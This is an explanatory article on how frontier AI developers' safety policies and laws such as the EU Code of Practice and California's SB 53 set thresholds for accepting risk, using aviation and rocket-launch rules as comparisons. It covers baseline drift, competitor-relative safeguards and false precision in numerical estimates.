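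| Policy | Severe harm | Standard for accepting the risk | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2026 | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | Remaining risk within "acceptable levels" | Capability tiers, mostly exploratory |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Existential threats, destabilized global systems and similar harms | A "strong argument" for safety, as a recommendation to the industry | Propensities count as evidence |
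| Google DeepMind, as scored in 2025 | Not defined | Thresholds tied to "heightened risk" | No explicit acceptance criteria |

### Risk compared with what?

Developers often judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline. This is reasonable for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, because a company should not have to answer for attacks that would have happened anyway. Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring the increase in absolute terms, since a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

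Whether a model passes depends on the baseline it is compared with. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers compare a model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. If the baseline moves with each release, every model can pass while the total risk keeps growing.

Suppose the yearly chance of a disastrous cyberattack is 1 percent without AI, and a rule lets each new model raise the existing risk by up to 0.1 percentage points.

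| Models released | Yearly risk if each adds the maximum | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the world without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| 5 | 1.5% | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| 10 | 2.0% | 0.1 points | 1 point |

After ten releases the risk has doubled, although no developer has broken the rule. Five companies that each release two models a year would reach ten releases in one year.

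Another problem is that some developers' safeguards can depend on what competitors do. Before its 2026 revision, Anthropic's policy allowed it to consider lowering its required safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI's policy also let it judge its safeguards relative to competitors' practices. This reasoning may be sound for each company individually, but if all of them follow it, the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest.

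Aviation's limits also started from a baseline, the accident record of earlier aircraft. But regulators turned that record into limits that every manufacturer of large airplanes has to meet. A manufacturer can't get a looser limit on the grounds that a rival's airplanes have become more dangerous.

A fixed date would prevent some of this drift, and both OpenAI and Anthropic use one in places. For its second tier for biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a team could do without a world-leading specialist whom it would have needed with only the best AI models of 2023. If developers agreed on a single date, outsiders could compare their estimates and add up the increases. Outsiders would still need to account for overlap, since an attacker who uses two models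 may gain little from the second.

### What the law requires

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. According to Stelling and colleagues, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk. Ziosi and colleagues add that developers must apply criteria for accepting risk, explain in a report why they went ahead with a model, and monitor it after release.

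The Code does not require numbers. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, a developer may express its risk estimates in any of several forms:

- a verbal score, such as "moderate" or "critical"
- a cell in a verbal risk matrix, such as an unlikely event with a high impact
- a range of probabilities paired with a range of damage in euros

Only the last of these could show whether a risk was above or below a limit like aviation's. A matrix with verbal categories would have the weaknesses of any other risk matrix. For example, two developers might mean very different things by "unlikely".

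The Code also requires a safety margin, which must allow for improvements in a model's capabilities after testing, tests that don't reveal everything the model can do, and safeguards that users get around. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' policies often lack such margins. OpenAI's new framework includes a qualitative one. If the company can't rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, it may treat the model as having reached it.

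California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. This may discourage precise commitments, because a regulator can test a promise that jailbreaks will succeed less than 1 percent of the time but would find it hard to prove that a company had failed to keep risks "acceptable".

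A vaguely worded rule is not always weak. The FAA's binding rule for large airplanes also uses words rather than numbers, but the agency publishes one numerical interpretation for all manufacturers. AI developers each define their own terms. Ziosi and colleagues argue that the uneven use of thresholds makes it hard for outsiders to understand the risks or the developers' choices.

### Would numbers give false precision?

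Ziosi and colleagues also warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty, making an estimate appear more exact than it is. The danger is greatest for risks with no relevant historical record, such as loss of control.

Suppose three experts estimate the yearly probability that a model will cause a certain disaster, and the company's limit is one in 1,000.

| Expert | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
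| First | 1 in 100 |
| Second | 1 in 10,000 |
| Third | 1 in 1 million |

The ordinary average is about one in 300, more than three times the limit, while the median is one in 10,000, a tenth of the limit. Both are common ways to combine estimates, so the company could pass or fail depending on which it chose. If it published only the final figure, readers would not learn that the experts disagreed by a factor of 10,000.

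If the company called the risk "low", the disagreement would remain and readers would be even less likely to discover it. A better remedy is to decide in advance how to combine the estimates and to publish their full range. A regulator could then require more safeguards when the range extends above the limit, even if the central estimate is below it.

Similar doubts apply to safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some researchers want safety cases to show that the probability of a catastrophe is below a set level. Ziosi and colleagues caution that safety cases were designed for mature technologies and cannot rule out unknown risks, so they could create unjustified confidence in AI.

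Even reliable estimates would not settle how to judge a model's total risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers' policies focus on accepting or rejecting risks one at a time and often do not explain how to combine them. American regulators of rocket launches faced a simpler version of this problem. They once set a separate limit of 3 × 10⁻⁵ for each of the risks from debris, toxic releases and blast, and later replaced these with a single limit of 10⁻⁴ for the three combined. Combining them was fairly easy because all three can be measured in the same unit. A general-purpose model might contribute to cyberattacks, discrimination and election manipulation, and there is no agreed way to add those risks together.
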